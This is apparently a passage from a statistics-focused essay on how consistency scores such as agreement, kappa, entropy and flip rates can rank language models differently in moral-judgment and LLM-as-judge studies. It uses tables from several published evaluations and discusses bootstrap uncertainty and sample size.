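*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows a clear reversal between raw agreement and kappa, though it studies research papers rather than moral dilemmas. Ji, Lu and colleagues had two people and a Gemini model answer yes-or-no questions about 96 transport papers. They ran the model ten times and averaged the results. The comparison is between questions instead of models, but the arithmetic is the same.

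| Question | All three raters agree | Fleiss' kappa | Share of rarer answer (main run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper share its code? | 96.8% | 0.83 | 7% |
| Does it share a data repository? | 91.6% | 0.36 | 5% |
| Is it a quantitative study? | 88.1% | 0.46 | 8% |
| Does it cite public data? | 68.7% | 0.49 | 30% |

Kappa ranks the last three questions in the reverse order of raw agreement. In the main run, pairs of raters disagreed about data repositories 5.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% expected by chance. They disagreed about cited data 20.1% of the time, compared with 42.2% expected by chance. Raters disagreed less often about repositories, but their disagreement was closer to the chance level, which gives repositories a lower kappa.

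The curve does not cause this reversal, because three raters choosing between two answers can only agree unanimously or split 2 to 1. Without the shuffling adjustment, the entropy scores would be 0.73 for repositories and 0.69 for cited data, the opposite order to kappa. With the adjustment, corrected entropy is 0.40 for repositories and 0.52 for cited data, almost exactly the kappas from the main run.

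A change of rank between two published columns isn't always a reversal in this sense. In the comparison of 21 model judges by Norman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 comes sixth on raw agreement with human labels on MT-Bench and thirteenth on kappa. But the two columns aren't calculated from the same answers, since only kappa seems to include human ties. The ranks also exaggerate the difference in kappa, which is 0.461 for the judge in sixth place and 0.440 for Claude Sonnet 4.

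The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva seems to offer a moral example. GPT-4.1 had the lowest normalised entropy of the four models but the highest flip rate after persuasion cues:

| Model | Normalised entropy | Three runs disagree | Persuasion flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 10.6% |

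But the prompts changed along with the score. The entropies come from repeats of unaltered posts, and the persuasion flips from posts with new information or rhetoric added. The middle column also comes from unaltered posts and ranks the models exactly as entropy does, so two different scores agree when the task is the same.

GPT-4.1's high persuasion rate measures how much the model responds to what a narrator adds. A model can repeat its answers reliably on a fixed post and still be the one most affected by a new sentence. The published rates understate the contrast between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 because they include flips that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the like-for-like noise floors estimated earlier leaves roughly 10 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and between 2 and 6 for DeepSeek V3.

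Within each model, the relationship was reversed, and posts with higher entropy flipped more often after alterations. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, though the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Entropy therefore helped predict which posts a given model would flip on, but not which model would flip most often after persuasion.

Nokhiz and colleagues score their answers in only one way, by the share of response pairs that contradict each other. Each model answered three variants of a question for each combination of scenario and ethical framework, which gives three pairs per combination. Their table for utilitarian prompts allows a second score, the share of scenarios with at least one contradiction:

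| Model | Contradictory pairs | Scenarios with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 12 | 1 of 4 |

GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B tie on the first score but not on the second, because one model's inconsistency is concentrated and the other's is scattered. Four scenarios are too few to generalize about either model.

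Entropy and kappa can't be calculated from these data, because a contradiction between two responses is not the same as a difference between two verdicts. If three responses each have a verdict and two of them differ, the third must differ from at least one of those two, so at least two pairs disagree. But several scenarios in the study have exactly one contradictory pair, which can happen when the third response is vague enough to be compatible with both of the others. To compare the scores, the researchers would first need to assign each response a verdict.

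### Reversals and sampling noise

A reversal between two models in one table may not appear on new dilemmas. A researcher can examine whether it would by bootstrapping over the dilemmas and counting how often each model wins on each score. Each draw should use the same dilemmas for both models, so that neither is scored on a harder set.

The exact bootstrap probabilities are easy to calculate for the invented models. Model A has the same split on every dilemma, so its flip rate and entropy are the same in every bootstrap sample. Model B's scores depend only on how many evenly split dilemmas the sample contains.

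| Outcome for A and B | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| B more consistent on both flip rate and entropy | 38% |
| A more consistent on both | 37% |
| The two scores disagree | 25% |

The disagreement appears only when a draw contains exactly four even splits, so we can't tell from these ten dilemmas whether the scores would disagree on a larger test. The reversal between A and C is much more stable. C has the lower flip rate and A has the higher kappa in 99.8% of draws, because their base rates are so different.

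The reversal that Ji and colleagues found might not hold for a different sample of 96 papers. Kappa varied little over their ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for repositories and 0.03 for cited data, but those runs repeated the model's answers on the same papers. Only 14 of the 288 answers about repositories in the main run were "yes", so removing a single paper on which all three raters said "yes" would lower kappa from 0.40 to 0.24. If the papers are a random sample, the published counts imply a standard error of between 0.14 and 0.20 for that kappa, which is larger than the 0.12 gap in kappa between the two questions. The difference in raw agreement is far too large to be chance.

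In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a study of models used as judges, two raw scores rank the same models in opposite orders. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, two of them about ethics, and repeated each comparison 50 times. His flip rate is the majority-deviation rate.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-deviation rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
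| 95% bootstrap interval | 7.7–19.4% | 7.7–20.3% |
| Questions with any disagreement | 21 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Highest rate on one question | 46% | 56% |

GPT-4o-mini is more consistent by majority deviation, but GPT-4.1-mini is more consistent by non-unanimity. The rankings differ for the same reason as with A and B. GPT-4.1-mini gave mixed answers on fewer questions, but on those questions it deviated from its majority answer 21% of the time on average, compared with 18% for GPT-4o-mini.

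However, neither difference is convincing. The bootstrap intervals almost coincide, and Yagubyan finds no meaningful difference in flip rates (p = 0.783). On the other measure, the judges differ by two questions, and even if they differed on only those two, a sign test would give p = 0.5. The data are compatible with two equally consistent judges, each scoring slightly better on a different measure by chance.

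Some tests can't distinguish the models even on a single score. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, once with extended reasoning off or minimal and once with it on. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases, and a model passed a pair if it gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
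|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Madur gives intervals of roughly ±0.20, so the models are effectively tied. He still rejects the hypothesis that paraphrasing causes a non-trivial number of flips, but ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion. An exact binomial interval for the pass rate after ten passes out of ten is 69% to 100%, so a model that passes all ten could still have a true flip rate of over 20%. A bootstrap interval would not show this uncertainty, because every resample of ten passes is also ten passes, which gives an interval of zero width.

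Madur also shows how to test whether two coefficients differ. On 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, Krippendorff's alpha between models rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning. He resampled the scenarios, calculated the difference in each draw, and found a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.36. Three of the scenarios were variants of one case, so he also resampled them as a unit, which hardly changed the interval. The interval includes zero, and he treats the improvement as suggestive.

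Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so some of the disagreement was probably due to chance and would have shrunk in any second set of answers. Over all the scenarios, alpha rose only from 0.781 to 0.789. A researcher who selects high-entropy dilemmas and then compares models on another score would have the same problem.

Adding more dilemmas would be the most effective way to settle a close ranking. Suppose one model never flips between paraphrases and another flips on 10% of pairs. A two-sided sign test needs at least six pairs on which only the second model flips to reach p < 0.05, and a benchmark would need about 60 paraphrase pairs to produce six on average. Showing that two scores rank the models differently requires even more data, because the models must differ significantly on both scores, in opposite directions.
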